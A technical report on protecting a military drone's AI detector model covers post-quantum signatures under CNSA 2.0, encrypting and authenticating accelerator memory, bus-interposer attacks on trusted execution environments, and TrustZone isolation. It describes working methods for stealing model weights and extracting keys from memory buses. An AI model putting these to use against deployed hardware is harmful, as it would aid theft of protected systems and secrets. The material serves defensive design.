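The security coprocessor that Vai and colleagues described in 2016 had a built-in elliptic-curve suite. This was reasonable, since elliptic curves offer short keys and fairly small circuits, and American policy favoured them. That policy was first revised to address quantum computers in the same year, according to *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements* (Stern, 2026), a presentation by NSA's lead for quantum resistance. Elliptic curves remained acceptable for the time being, but NSA named their successors in 2022, and from January 2027 a new military system can't rely on elliptic curves without an exception.

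The coprocessor's polymer coating, start-up order and symmetric encryption are as useful as before. Only the public-key part is outdated, but it establishes which components the coprocessor trusts. If an owner had built the design in an FPGA, a new bitstream could replace the elliptic-curve circuit with a post-quantum one, provided the larger circuit fitted. With a fixed chip, the owner would need new hardware or would have to run the new algorithms in software, outside the protection the coprocessor was meant to provide.

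### CNSA 2.0

The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0) is the set of algorithms that NSA approves for protecting national security systems with public cryptography. Stern counts weapon systems as national security systems. Equipment that NSA calls high-grade follows separate guidance, so the suite does not cover all American military cryptography.

| Job | Approved algorithm | Possible use on the drone |
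|---|---|---|
| Symmetric encryption | AES-256 | Model file and recordings |
| Key exchange | ML-KEM-1024 | Flight key, radio sessions |
| Signatures of any kind | ML-DSA-87 | Model files, certificates |
| Signatures on firmware and software only | LMS or XMSS | First check at start-up |
| Hashing | SHA-384 or SHA-512; SHA-3 for internal hardware checks | Fingerprints of files and keys |

ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. LMS and XMSS use only a hash function.

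New acquisitions must comply with the suite from 1 January 2027. Owners must phase out equipment that cannot support it by 31 December 2030, and use of the suite becomes mandatory a year later. NSA qualifies each date with "unless otherwise noted", and owners of fielded systems can apply for waivers. NSA also advises buyers to choose equipment with spare memory and processing power, so that a software update can add later algorithms.

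A partial migration protects encryption much better than it protects signatures. Stern calculates that if 99 per cent of devices have migrated, about 98 per cent of links are safe, because both ends of a link must have migrated and 0.99 × 0.99 is 0.98. Authentication does not improve gradually in this way, because as long as the network still accepts old credentials, an attacker can forge one and pose as an old device to any other. An agile device has the same weakness if it accepts both old and new signatures, so the owner eventually has to disable the old algorithm, for instance by burning a fuse.

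### The events of 2026

HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme, was a candidate in NIST's search for further post-quantum standards. Many saw it as a successor to Falcon, an earlier lattice signature, according to the slides of *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026). On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that researchers found with the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The attack uses a hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice, and offsetting it would have required doubling the size of HAWK's keys. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme the next day. They agreed that the attack roughly halves the block size needed in lattice reduction, the main method of attacking such schemes.

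Nobody had deployed HAWK, so its withdrawal did not harm device owners. A manufacturer that had hardwired HAWK early for its efficiency would have been left with an obsolete chip.

In November, Anthropic shared further results on the lattices behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. A group of cryptographers reviewed them in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The new quantum attack becomes relatively efficient as one dimension of the lattice grows, but both standards fix that dimension at 256 and gain strength in another way. The attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even their smallest versions, making it much less efficient than older attacks that are already impractical. CIRG expects the attack to improve but does not know whether it will ever threaten the standards. It recommends continuing the migration at the highest security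 level each application can support. CNSA 2.0 already requires the highest level of both standards.

In an advisory on 2 December, NSA urged owners and vendors of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the advisory tells them to list the public-key algorithms they use and to triage equipment they cannot patch. That equipment would include a chip with an elliptic-curve check in read-only memory. NSA and two other government bodies also said that recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

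On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses had always existed, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice results. The companies had told the US government first, and they moved their own migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

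They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The statement contains no estimate of what an attack would cost. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. Neither the companies nor NSA has confirmed this.

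A public-key algorithm may now weaken before any large quantum computer exists, so the missile's designer can no longer treat 2046 as the main concern and 2030 as safe. Elliptic-curve signatures are a poor choice for a new chip whether or not Prince is right, because CNSA 2.0 excludes them.

### What post-quantum hardware costs

*AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually complete figures for a working civilian device. The device combines ML-KEM, ML-DSA and protected key storage on one mid-range FPGA connected to a computer.

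| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of the FPGA's logic slices in use | 98.5 per cent |
| Power, whole chip | 5.55 W |
| Power, cryptographic core | 1.62 W |
| ML-DSA: check a signature | 1.27 ms |
| ML-DSA: make a signature (favourable case) | 2.08 ms |
| ML-KEM: lock a key for a recipient | 0.54 ms |
| ML-KEM: recover a key | 0.73 ms |

These figures are for ML-KEM-768 and ML-DSA-65, one level below what CNSA 2.0 requires. At the required level, checking a signature involves a table of 56 polynomials instead of 30, so it might take nearly twice as long. The design is not claimed to resist side-channel attacks, and countermeasures would add to its size. It also runs on a 7-Series chip, and post-quantum algorithms do not fix the flaw that let Starbleed break that family's bitstream encryption.

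A small drone could hardly spare a whole FPGA and 1.6 watts, but it does not need most of that because it only checks signatures at start-up. Checking a signature involves no secret key, so it needs no protection against leakage. At the speed and core power that Park and colleagues measured, each check uses about 2 millijoules. The drone could also do without a special circuit. Optimised software on a desktop processor checks a signature in around 0.1 milliseconds or less, and although a drone's processor will be slower, a few milliseconds once per flight would not matter.

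Message size is the greater burden on a radio link. An ML-KEM-1024 exchange sends a public key and a reply of 1,568 bytes each. Over a jammed link that still carries 10 kilobits a second, the exchange takes 2.5 seconds, while a typical elliptic-curve exchange takes less than 0.2 seconds. The operator can avoid the delay by agreeing on keys before take-off.

Errors in a fixed chip are also expensive to correct. The accelerator passed all its standard tests despite a flaw in its signing circuit. ML-DSA generates candidate signatures until one passes its checks, but the circuit accepted or rejected candidates before it had checked their last one or two numbers. The flaw appeared only when a particular message reached its fifth candidate. Park and colleagues found it through long randomised testing and fixed it by reconfiguring the FPGA, which the owner of a fixed chip could not have done.

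### Hash-based and hybrid signatures for firmware

Because the first signature check is hard to replace, a designer might use the most conservative algorithm available for it and implement everything else in updatable software. Hash-based signatures are the obvious candidate for that first check.

In LMS, the signer takes a random secret number and hashes it 255 times in a row. The final number in this chain is public. To sign a byte with the value 100, the signer reveals the number reached after 100 hashes. The drone hashes that number another 155 times and checks that the result matches the public number. An attacker cannot run the hash backwards to sign a smaller value but can easily hash forwards to sign a larger one, so the signer also signs a checksum that goes down whenever a byte goes up. With the 24-byte hashes that NSA recommends, 26 chains cover the firmware's fingerprint and the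 checksum.

Each set of chains can safely sign only once, because a second signature reveals more points on the same chains. The developer therefore prepares many sets and joins their public ends in a tree of hashes, whose root serves as the public key. A ten-level tree provides 1,024 signatures, and the drone computes about 3,300 hashes to check one. Each signature is about 900 bytes long, compared with 4,627 bytes for an ML-DSA-87 signature.

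The case for using LMS at start-up is strong. Its security depends on hash functions, which have a long record of withstanding attack, and the November lattice results do not affect it. A fifteen-level tree provides 32,768 signatures, while daily updates for twenty years need only about 7,300. NSA has preferred that developers begin with LMS or XMSS rather than wait for certified ML-DSA products.

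The main danger is at the developer's premises, where a signing machine restored from last week's backup may use the same chains twice. An attacker who has both signatures may be able to forge another. NSA recommends keeping the count in dedicated hardware and designing backups so that they cannot cause reuse. A twenty-level tree would also run out of signatures halfway through a fleet of two million drones if each drone needed its own package, and NSA does not allow the variants that link several trees. It suggests ML-DSA for such cases. SLH-DSA, a hash-based scheme that needs no count, has signatures of roughly 8 to 50 kilobytes, and NSA has not approved it for national security systems.

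LMS also cannot exchange keys, so the drone still needs ML-KEM for its radio and recordings. LMS cannot compensate for a faulty signature check either, such as the one *JustSTART* bypassed in UltraScale chips.

A *hybrid* signature combines two algorithms and is valid only if both parts pass, so an attacker must break both. CIRG encourages hybrids based on different mathematics. NSA does not require hybrids and tells owners not to use them on mission systems without a specific exception. It argues that more products fail because of implementation or configuration errors than because of broken algorithms, and that hybrids add complexity and require a second migration later. One exception is an internet protocol in which ML-KEM's large public key does not fit in the opening message, so the devices perform a smaller, older exchange first.

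NSA's guidance dates from 2024, before the lattice results, and NSA's confidence in ML-DSA alone now looks somewhat less justified. For firmware, LMS is an alternative to ML-DSA, whether alone or combined with an elliptic curve, and it already avoids the lattice risk. Adding ML-DSA to LMS would mainly protect against a developer who uses the same hash chains twice. That protection may justify an extra 7 kilobytes and a few milliseconds in a missile that nobody can recall. For a drone that will last a few months, careful control of the signing machine is probably enough.

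## Encrypting and checking the accelerator's external memory

The key hierarchy protects the drone's model file only until the drone starts. An accelerator has to multiply by the unencrypted weights, so something on board must decrypt them first. If the processor decrypts the file and copies the weights into external memory, they cross the bus in readable form for every frame. To prevent this, the accelerator chip needs its own encryption circuit between its memory interface and its multipliers. The bus then carries only ciphertext, and the memory chips store only ciphertext.

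Software cannot replace this circuit because an encryption program may itself be in the memory that the attacker is reading, as Zuo, Hua and colleagues point out in *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators* (2020). The circuit also has to encrypt the intermediate results. A layer multiplies its inputs X by its weights W to get its outputs Y, so an attacker who reads X and Y for enough frames can calculate W without reading the weights themselves.

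Memory encryption also helps if an enemy chills the memory chips of a drone that has just lost power to preserve their contents. The chips hold only ciphertext, and the key, which is inside the accelerator, normally disappears with the power. However, Lee and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers made the internal memory of general-purpose processors also keep its contents without power, and they think the method could work on accelerators.

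### Counter mode

The simplest method is to encrypt every 16-byte block directly with the same key. Equal plaintext then gives equal ciphertext, and a neural network's data contains many repeated values, especially zeros, so an attacker would see where they are. Most designs use *counter mode* instead:

C = P ⊕ AES_K(address, version)

P is the plaintext, C the ciphertext and K the key. The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. AES turns the block's address and a *version number* into a random-looking string called a pad, without processing the data itself. The chip then XORs the data with the pad. For a single weight with the value 5, or 00000101, and a pad of 01100110, the ciphertext is 01100011. XORing this with the same pad gives 00000101 again.

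Counter mode is fast because the pad does not depend on the data. The chip can compute the pad while it waits for the memory to deliver the ciphertext, as Xuan, Xuan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design*. Only the XOR remains when the data arrives.

The address gives each location its own pad, and the version number has to change whenever the chip writes new data to the same location. Suppose it writes P₁ and later P₂ to one address under the same version number. The two pads are identical and cancel out:

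C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂

An attacker who has recorded both ciphertexts can compute the difference between the two plaintexts without knowing the key. If P₁ was all zeros, C₁ is the pad, and the attacker can decrypt P₂ completely. Many networks replace negative intermediate results with zero, which makes long runs of zeros common.

Version numbers kept in the chip's working memory reset to zero after a restart, and an enemy can restart a captured drone as often as they like. The chip therefore needs a new random key at every start. *GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020), a design for a protected accelerator, creates one at the beginning of each session. The chip then decrypts the model file and re-encrypts the weights under the new key. On the test hardware, this took between 2 and 43 milliseconds, depending on the neural network.

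### Detecting altered and outdated data

Some encryption modes, including counter mode, let an attacker flip chosen bits of the weights without being able to read them. The accelerator therefore needs a message authentication code for each block of memory, computed from the data, its address and its version number. Including the address prevents an attacker from moving a valid block to another place, and including the version number prevents them from restoring an old one.

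An 8-byte code gives a forger one chance in 2^64 per attempt. Its cost depends on how much data it covers:

| Data per 8-byte code | Extra traffic | Extra on the drone's bus | Codes for the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bytes | 12.5 per cent | 94 MB a second | 3.1 MB |
| 512 bytes | 1.6 per cent | 12 MB a second | 391 KB |
| 4,096 bytes | 0.2 per cent | 1.5 MB a second | 49 KB |

Large blocks suit weights because the accelerator reads weights in long, regular runs. At 4,096 bytes per block, the codes used to check them might even fit inside the accelerator. Large blocks suit intermediate results less well, because the accelerator has to read a whole block to check any part of it, and a layer often needs only a small part of what the previous layer wrote.

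The codes guarantee freshness only if the chip uses the right version number. If the version numbers are also stored in external memory, an attacker can restore an old block with its old code and version number, and the three will match.

The traditional remedy is a *hash tree*. The chip hashes the codes in groups of eight, then hashes the results the same way until one hash is left. This hash, the root, stays inside the chip. If an attacker restores old data, the hashes above it no longer match, and the attacker cannot change the root to hide this. With 64-byte blocks, the drone's model has 390,625 codes, and the tree above them has seven levels. Checking one block can take another memory read at each level, although the chip can avoid some of these reads by keeping recently used hashes inside.

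Xuan and colleagues simulated the total overhead of memory protection on a phone-class accelerator. With 64-byte blocks, stored version numbers and a hash tree, as in an earlier Intel design for ordinary processors, the accelerator moved 28 per cent more data and ran 21 per cent slower.

### How many encryption engines?

Besides handling the extra traffic, the chip has to produce pads as fast as data arrives. A *pipelined* AES engine works on several blocks at once and finishes one every clock cycle. Each block is 16 bytes, so at 500 MHz the engine supplies 8 GB a second. Re-reading the drone's weights takes 750 MB a second, less than a tenth of that.

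The 2026 paper lists such an engine at 78,800 logic gates and 165 picojoules per block, so encryption for the drone's weights would use about 8 milliwatts. It also lists an engine an eighth of the size that needs 11 cycles per block. At 500 MHz, the smaller engine supplies 727 MB a second, which is just too little for the drone, but two would be enough for the weights. Intermediate results would add to the load.

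A larger module with about 200 GB a second of memory bandwidth needs 25 pipelined engines, which together have nearly 2 million gates and would use about 2 watts at full speed. For a different engine that Hua and colleagues cite, the same calculation gives about 6 watts. Both figures leave out the circuits that compute authentication codes. They probably also assume AES-128, which GuardNN uses, whereas CNSA 2.0 requires AES-256, whose extra rounds would add about 40 per cent to the power. A large vehicle can spare a few watts for this, but on a small drone they would leave less power for the accelerator.

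Using too few encryption engines can lose far more in performance than it saves in hardware. Zuo and colleagues simulated a graphics processor with roughly 177 GB a second of memory bandwidth and six AES engines that could together process 48 GB a second. Encrypting all data in external memory made inference take 39 to 60 per cent longer, mainly because data reached the multipliers too slowly.

### Predictable version numbers

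An ordinary processor has to store a version number for every memory block because programs can write anywhere at any time. An accelerator running a fixed network follows the same schedule for every frame, so the chip can compute the version numbers instead of storing them. Most recent designs use this method.

The chip writes the weights once at start-up and then only reads them, so their version number can be a constant. For intermediate results, the frame number and layer number can together serve as the version number if each layer writes its results once per frame. When layer 12 writes its output for frame 1,000, the version number is (1,000, 12). Layer 13 uses the same two numbers to read that output. If an attacker has meanwhile restored the output from frame 999, the old output's code does not match, and the chip detects the replay without a hash tree. At 3,000 layers a second, a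 64-bit version number would take almost 200 million years to run out.

Many layers are too big to finish in one pass, so the chip writes partial sums to memory, reads them back and adds to them. Shrivastava and Sarangi (2022), in *Seculator*, found that the version numbers still follow a simple pattern. Suppose a layer has two input channels (for instance, two colours of a picture) and three output channels. The chip processes the first input channel and writes three partial results with version number 1, then processes the second and writes the updated results with version number 2. The sequence is 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, and it repeats for each part of the picture. A small circuit can generate every version number in the layer from three values: how many times each version number occurs in a row, the highest version number, and how many times the sequence repeats.

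This works only if the schedule does not depend on the data. Both papers exclude networks that save power by skipping calculations depending on the data values. It also doesn't work for the operating system and navigation software, which often share the same memory chips and write to them irregularly. On such a module, the accelerator's data can have low-overhead freshness protection, but the rest needs a hash tree or must go without freshness protection.

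### Four designs compared

GuardNN computes version numbers from a few counters on the accelerator and stores one authentication code per 512 bytes in external memory. Hua and colleagues built an FPGA prototype with encryption only, which ran at most 3.1 per cent slower than the unprotected accelerator. They simulated the version with authentication codes, which added 2.4 per cent to memory traffic. Their text gives this version's average slowdown for inference as 1.05 per cent, but their comparison table lists a factor of 1.05 for one network, and the 5 per cent slowdown this implies is more plausible.

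GuardNN's encryption-only mode is meant for a customer who sends private data to someone else's computer. It can protect secrets without integrity checks because every result leaves the accelerator encrypted for the customer. But a drone's flight computer needs detections it can read, and an attacker who can also read them could alter the encrypted weights and watch how the detections change. Lee and colleagues describe research that revealed a network's weights by comparing correct and disturbed results. The drone therefore needs integrity checks to keep its weights secret as well as to keep its detections correct.

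Seculator stores no authentication codes in external memory. As the accelerator writes and reads a layer's data, it XORs the codes of all the blocks into running totals inside the chip. At the end, the total for everything written has to match the total for everything read. In simulation, Seculator was 16 per cent faster than TNPU, a rival design that was 22 per cent slower than an unprotected accelerator. This suggests Seculator is about a tenth slower than the unprotected one.

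Xuan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SeDA*, also combine codes into one per layer, or one for all the weights. They warn that XOR ignores order, so an attacker could swap two blocks within a layer without changing the total. They prevent this by including each block's position in its code, as Seculator already did. Their simulations showed a slowdown of less than 1 per cent. The February 2026 paper, from the same group, adds a way to choose the block size. If one layer writes pieces six rows high and the next reads pieces four rows high, blocks of two rows fit both, so the chip does not have to check anything twice.

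| Design | Authentication codes | Evidence | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardNN, by Hua and colleagues | One per 512 bytes, in external memory | FPGA prototype for encryption; simulation for codes | Up to 3.1 per cent slower; about 5 per cent with codes |
| Seculator, by Shrivastava and Sarangi | One total per layer, on the chip | Simulation, with circuit size estimated by design software | About 10 per cent slower, by inference |
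| SeDA, by Xuan and colleagues | Per layer or per model | Simulation | Under 1 per cent slower; 0.03 to 0.12 per cent more traffic |
| 2026 co-design, by Xuan and colleagues | Per layer or per model, with calculated block sizes | Simulation | Negligible slowdown; the same extra traffic; under 1.6 per cent more memory energy |

These overheads are hard to compare because each group ran its own simulations of rival designs. Shrivastava and Sarangi found that GuardNN ran 44 per cent slower than an unprotected accelerator, nine times the slowdown reported in GuardNN's own paper. They simulated it with 64-byte blocks, arguing that 512-byte blocks would force the next layer to read data in an unsuitable order. The accelerators in the SeDA and 2026 simulations also had only 10 or 20 GB a second of memory bandwidth, so their results are a poor guide to a module with 200 GB a second.

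Checking a whole layer at once delays the detection of tampering. With a single code for the entire model, the chip can't detect an alteration until inference ends. This is acceptable if the chip withholds the detector's output until the check has passed, which delays the output by at most one frame on the drone. But Seculator reboots the system when a check fails. An attacker could deliberately trigger a reboot, and a random memory error could cause one even if it would hardly have affected the detector. With a code for each block, the chip could reread the faulty block before rebooting.

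SeDA's method of using fewer AES engines is more worrying. It runs AES once for a block of, say, 64 bytes and makes a separate pad for each 16-byte piece by XORing the result with AES's *round keys*, which AES derives from the main key for internal use. Each pad looks random on its own, as Xuan and colleagues argue, but the pads within a block differ by fixed amounts. If every block uses the same round keys, one encrypted block of zeros reveals these amounts, and anyone who knows one piece of another block can then work out the rest of it. The leak could also expose the main key, because the calculation that derives the round keys from it is public and reversible. The 2026 version combines round keys at random, which yields up to 1,024 pads with AES-128 but does not make them independent.

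This risk is unnecessary in the reconnaissance drone. One ordinary pipelined encryption engine can generate a separate pad for each 16-byte piece with capacity to spare, and an authentication code for every 4,096 bytes of weights adds almost no overhead.

### Encrypting only the important weights

SEAL, a design by Zuo and colleagues, also needs fewer encryption engines, but for a different reason: it encrypts only about half of the weights. It measures the importance of each row of weights by adding up their absolute values, then encrypts the rows with the largest sums. It also encrypts the inputs that the accelerator multiplies by those rows, since an attacker could otherwise calculate the weights from the inputs and outputs. In simulation, this reduced the increase in inference time from 39–60 per cent to 5–7 per cent.

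Leaving some weights readable may help a thief. To measure how much, Zuo and colleagues simulated the theft of three image classifiers trained on a standard set of small pictures. The thief knew the network's structure and had 5,000 pictures of the same kind, plus 40,000 generated ones that the stolen device had labelled. The thief kept the readable weights and trained replacements for the rest.

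| Knowledge of the weights | Accuracy of the thief's copy |
|---|---|
| All weights | About 94 per cent |
| All except the most important 20 per cent | About 80 per cent |
| All except the most important 40 per cent | About 75 per cent |
| None | About 75 per cent |

With 40 per cent of the weights encrypted, the readable weights no longer made the copy more accurate. Zuo and colleagues also used the copies to design misleading pictures and tried these on the original network. The readable weights stopped helping with this when around 50 per cent of the weights were encrypted, so the researchers chose that level.

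The experiment is a fair test of one thief's approach, but other approaches might recover more. SEAL's threshold depends on the training method, networks and pictures used in the test, whereas AES protects data against any known method. In the drone's case, 12.5 million weights would cross the bus in readable form. If the developer had adapted a public model, as many do, those weights might reveal which one, and the thief could use the public version to estimate the encrypted half. An enemy can also keep a recording and try again when methods improve.

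SEAL leaves integrity checking to other techniques, and the weights it leaves unencrypted are easy to alter if nothing checks them. The main reason to use SEAL was that the memory bus was twenty times faster than the 8 GB/s encryption engine. The small drone has no such gap, so SEAL would reduce its protection without any benefit. On a 200 GB/s module, SEAL could save a watt or more, but full encryption with enough engines still seems better for a model that has to stay secret for years.

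### What encryption leaves visible

An observer on the bus can still see which addresses the accelerator reads and writes, and when. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) explains that standard memory chips cannot receive encrypted addresses. On ordinary processors, the sequence of addresses can reveal secrets because programs often use secret values to decide what to look up.

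An accelerator with a fixed schedule reveals less through its memory addresses, because they are the same whatever the picture shows and whatever the weights are. The addresses still reveal the network's structure, since an attacker can see where one layer's output becomes the next layer's input and how large it is. Hua and colleagues treat the structure as public. Shrivastava and Sarangi also tested an extension called Seculator+, which hides each layer's true size by padding it with meaningless data, but this requires extra calculation. For a detector based on a well-known type of network, hiding the structure probably doesn't justify much extra power.

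The encryption engine can also leak its key through its power use, which none of these designs addresses.

### Cheap devices on the memory bus

Server processors have encrypted their memory for years, but Intel dropped some safeguards to cover more of it. Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are trusted execution environments, which protect a customer's programs even from the operating system or the cloud company. According to Shrivastava and Sarangi, SGX originally used counter mode, authentication codes and a hash tree, but these limited the protected memory to 256 MB or less. To protect up to 512 GB on its servers, Intel gave up the counters and the tree.

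The replacement, a mode called AES-XTS, uses the key, the address and the data but no version number, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. In a doctoral thesis at the University of Lübeck, Wilke showed on SEV-SNP that watching the ciphertext for changes can reveal information about the plaintext. Makers responded by preventing software from reading the ciphertext, but a device on the bus can still read it.

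Three attacks in 2025 used such a device, called an *interposer*, between the processor and its memory:

| Attack | Device | Access and method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under 50 euros, DDR4 memory | Brief physical access; redirects addresses | Read and write access to SGX memory; false evidence from SEV |
| WireTap | Under $1,000, DDR4 memory | Physical access; only records traffic | Key with which an SGX machine proves that it is genuine |
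| TEE.fail | Under $1,000, DDR5 memory | Physical access and control of the operating system; only records traffic | Similar keys from current Intel servers; signing keys from a protected program on AMD |

Battering RAM uses an interposer that behaves normally during start-up checks and redirects protected memory addresses only when someone flips a switch, according to the researchers quoted in The Hacker News (2025). The attacker can then alter encrypted memory or replay old contents. KU Leuven, where several of the researchers are based, attributes the vulnerability to the hardware design and says software cannot easily fix it. SecurityWeek reports that the interposer works only with DDR4, although the researchers expect that a more advanced one could attack DDR5.

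WireTap reads traffic on the bus without changing it. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes the attack's interposer as a passive device made from second-hand electronics. Intel (2025) explains that the researchers used it to build a dictionary of ciphertexts with known plaintexts. When one of these ciphertexts appeared again, they could look up its plaintext, and matches found while a program was signing something revealed the program's signing key.

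In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended this method to DDR5, the current generation of server memory. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but they needed only tweezers, simple soldering irons and an outdated logic analyser, which records digital signals. They also had to modify the operating system so that the data they wanted passed through the one memory channel they could observe. The stolen keys let them run work outside all protection while the machine appeared secure.

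Intel, in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD, in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), both classify physical attacks of this kind as outside the protection they promise for their products. Intel states that AES-XTS offers limited confidentiality and no protection against physical alteration or replay. Some of its newer processors have an optional integrity mode that helps against the redirection used in Battering RAM. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change the encryption method in existing chips with an update.

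The attacks exploited the lack of version numbers and integrity checks, without breaking AES, and each one revealed secrets. A maker who leaves out freshness protection to save bandwidth may therefore lose confidentiality too, even if the data doesn't need to be up to date.

The effect on an accelerator's weights would be smaller than on a server's keys. The chip writes the weights only once, and a dictionary is of little use against a block of 16 weights whose values the attacker cannot predict. But if the drone's processor decrypts the model key in memory that uses the same kind of encryption, an attacker could target that key instead. Intermediate results would also leak, because a part of the picture that stays the same from frame to frame would produce the same ciphertext each time.

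### Soldered memory

Server memory comes on modules that plug into sockets, and an attacker can insert an interposer into the socket. A drone's memory chips are usually soldered to the circuit board, often with their contacts hidden underneath, or stacked on top of the processor. To insert an interposer, an attacker would have to remove the memory chip and solder it back on top of the interposer without damaging either. None of the three attacks did this, so their prices do not apply to a drone.

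The weakness in the encryption does not depend on the socket, however. If a drone's processor encrypts its memory without version numbers, anyone who attaches a device to the memory wires can use the same principles. Profile A3 has enough access to do this in many designs, and an enemy who has collected twenty identical drones can ruin several while practising. TEE.fail also required control of the operating system, which may be a greater obstacle, because a drone with secure boot will not run a modified operating system unless the enemy finds another flaw.

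The difficulty of the attack also depends on the drone's state at capture. If the battery is dead and the drone can start without a code, the enemy can take their time soldering before they switch it on. If the drone is still running and needs a code to restart, removing the memory chip would lose the chip's contents and end the session. The enemy would have to attach probes to live wires, perhaps through test points the manufacturer left on the board. A designer can make this much harder by burying the memory wires in the board's inner layers and leaving out the test points.

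Memory inside the accelerator's package is better protected than external memory. Lee and colleagues note that some designers of graphics processors trust this memory and do not encrypt it. That is risky for a drone that an enemy may take to a laboratory, since an attacker matching profile A4 can open the package. The small drone's accelerator needs only one engine to encrypt its weights, so there is little reason to leave them unencrypted even inside the package.

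## Isolating the model from the device's other software

Memory encryption protects against an enemy with a probe on the bus, but not against a malicious program on the drone's own processor. The chip decrypts data for any software that has permission to read it, and the operating system normally has permission to read everything. Secure boot only partly helps, because genuine software can have flaws. An attacker with profile A2 might use a manipulated map file, sent over the data link, to exploit a flaw in the navigation program, take over the operating system and send the weights back by radio, all without touching the drone.

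A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a hardware-isolated region that the device's operating system cannot read or change. *SoK* (Schneider, Masti and colleagues, 2022), a survey of TEEs, lists four things they provide: a launch that others can verify, isolation while running, trusted input and output, and secure storage. The *trusted computing base* is everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold. A TEE removes the whole operating system and its drivers from the detector's trusted computing base, leaving only the hardware and a small amount of software inside the region. A flaw elsewhere may still stop the detector, but it should not reveal the weights.

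### Isolation is not encryption

Arm's TrustZone is the most widely used TEE on small devices. It divides the processor's work between a normal world, which runs an ordinary operating system such as Linux, and a secure world, which runs its own small operating system, often the open-source OP-TEE. Programs in the secure world are called trusted applications. Each memory request carries an extra bit that shows which world it comes from, and the hardware blocks normal-world requests for secure addresses.

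The extra bit controls access to memory but does not encrypt it. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, describes TrustZone's region of external memory as holding sensitive data unencrypted. A probe on the memory wires bypasses the processor, so the bit cannot stop it. However, Vandenberghe, Gunn and colleagues (2026) state in *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* that OP-TEE encrypts everything in the secure world. Because these sources disagree, a drone's designer should check whether secure memory is encrypted on the particular chip. A device that faces both hostile software and capture needs isolation and memory encryption.

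Isolation also does not make a chip resistant to physical attack. Oesch and colleagues point out that attackers have broken both TrustZone and Intel's SGX by inducing faults through the processor's power management.

### Why the accelerator is the difficult part

Running the whole detector inside the TEE would be simplest, but secure memory is usually small. *Confidential Deep Learning* (2019) reported a limit of roughly 7 MB for an OP-TEE application. On the smallest microcontrollers, the limit is tens of kilobytes, according to *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026). The drone detector's weights alone take 25 MB. Developers can reserve more memory when they build the secure system, but the rest of the device then can't use it.

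Speed is a bigger obstacle, because many TEEs cover only the main processor. *SpliTEE* (2026) found that a language model ran 10 to 27 times faster on a graphics processor (GPU) than inside Intel's TDX, which has no access to one. In *TEESlice*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran five image classifiers entirely inside SGX on a desktop computer. The classifiers processed between 1.3 and 7.7 images a second, fewer than the 30 the drone's camera delivers. On an unprotected GPU, they processed 84 to 495.

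Vandenberghe and colleagues tried the simple plan on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin, a module from the same family as the one in the Vector drone. They compiled a small vision network into a 14.9 MiB trusted application, which was too large for OP-TEE to load. They got around this by converting the network to WebAssembly, a portable program format, and using memory from outside the application's allotment, which left less memory for other trusted applications.

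Moving the converted network from Linux into TrustZone slowed it by about 6 per cent. However, the conversion had already nearly doubled the network's running time, and the GPU was unavailable throughout. The published time per image is 408 microseconds, but the network needs about 300 million multiplications per image, too many for one processor core to do in that time. The correct figure is probably 408 milliseconds, which would let the drone analyse between two and three frames a second.

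Letting the trusted application use the GPU is not a simple fix. *TEE-X* (2026), another project that used OP-TEE on NVIDIA's software, kept its calculations on the processor because using the GPU could have exposed the weights. It saved secure memory by leaving weights in memory shared with the normal world. The ordinary operating system can read that memory, so the weights remain secret only if they stay encrypted there. In *ASGARD*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that earlier designs with the whole network inside a TEE either ran only on the processor or required large changes to the accelerator maker's closed-source software.

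### Running only some layers inside

*DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2020) split the network, running the first layers in the normal world and the last ones in TrustZone, on a development board comparable to a phone. Hiding only the output layer reduced performance by 3 per cent, and filling the available secure memory reduced it by up to 10 per cent.

Mo and colleagues aimed to prevent *membership inference*, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. With the output layer hidden, the attacker did no better than guessing. Membership inference could matter to an army, because a positive answer for a photograph of a certain airfield would suggest that the drone's owner has pictures of it. But they did not try to prevent theft of the model, and a thief could read every layer outside TrustZone.

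Later designs did try to prevent theft by hiding different parts of the network. Li and colleagues tested five such splits, including DarkneTZ's, against a thief who can download public models. When a developer adapts a public model with private data, the adjusted weights often stay close to the originals. The thief can therefore take the same public model, copy in the weights the device exposes, use the public weights in place of the hidden ones, and fine-tune the result with a few answers from the stolen device.

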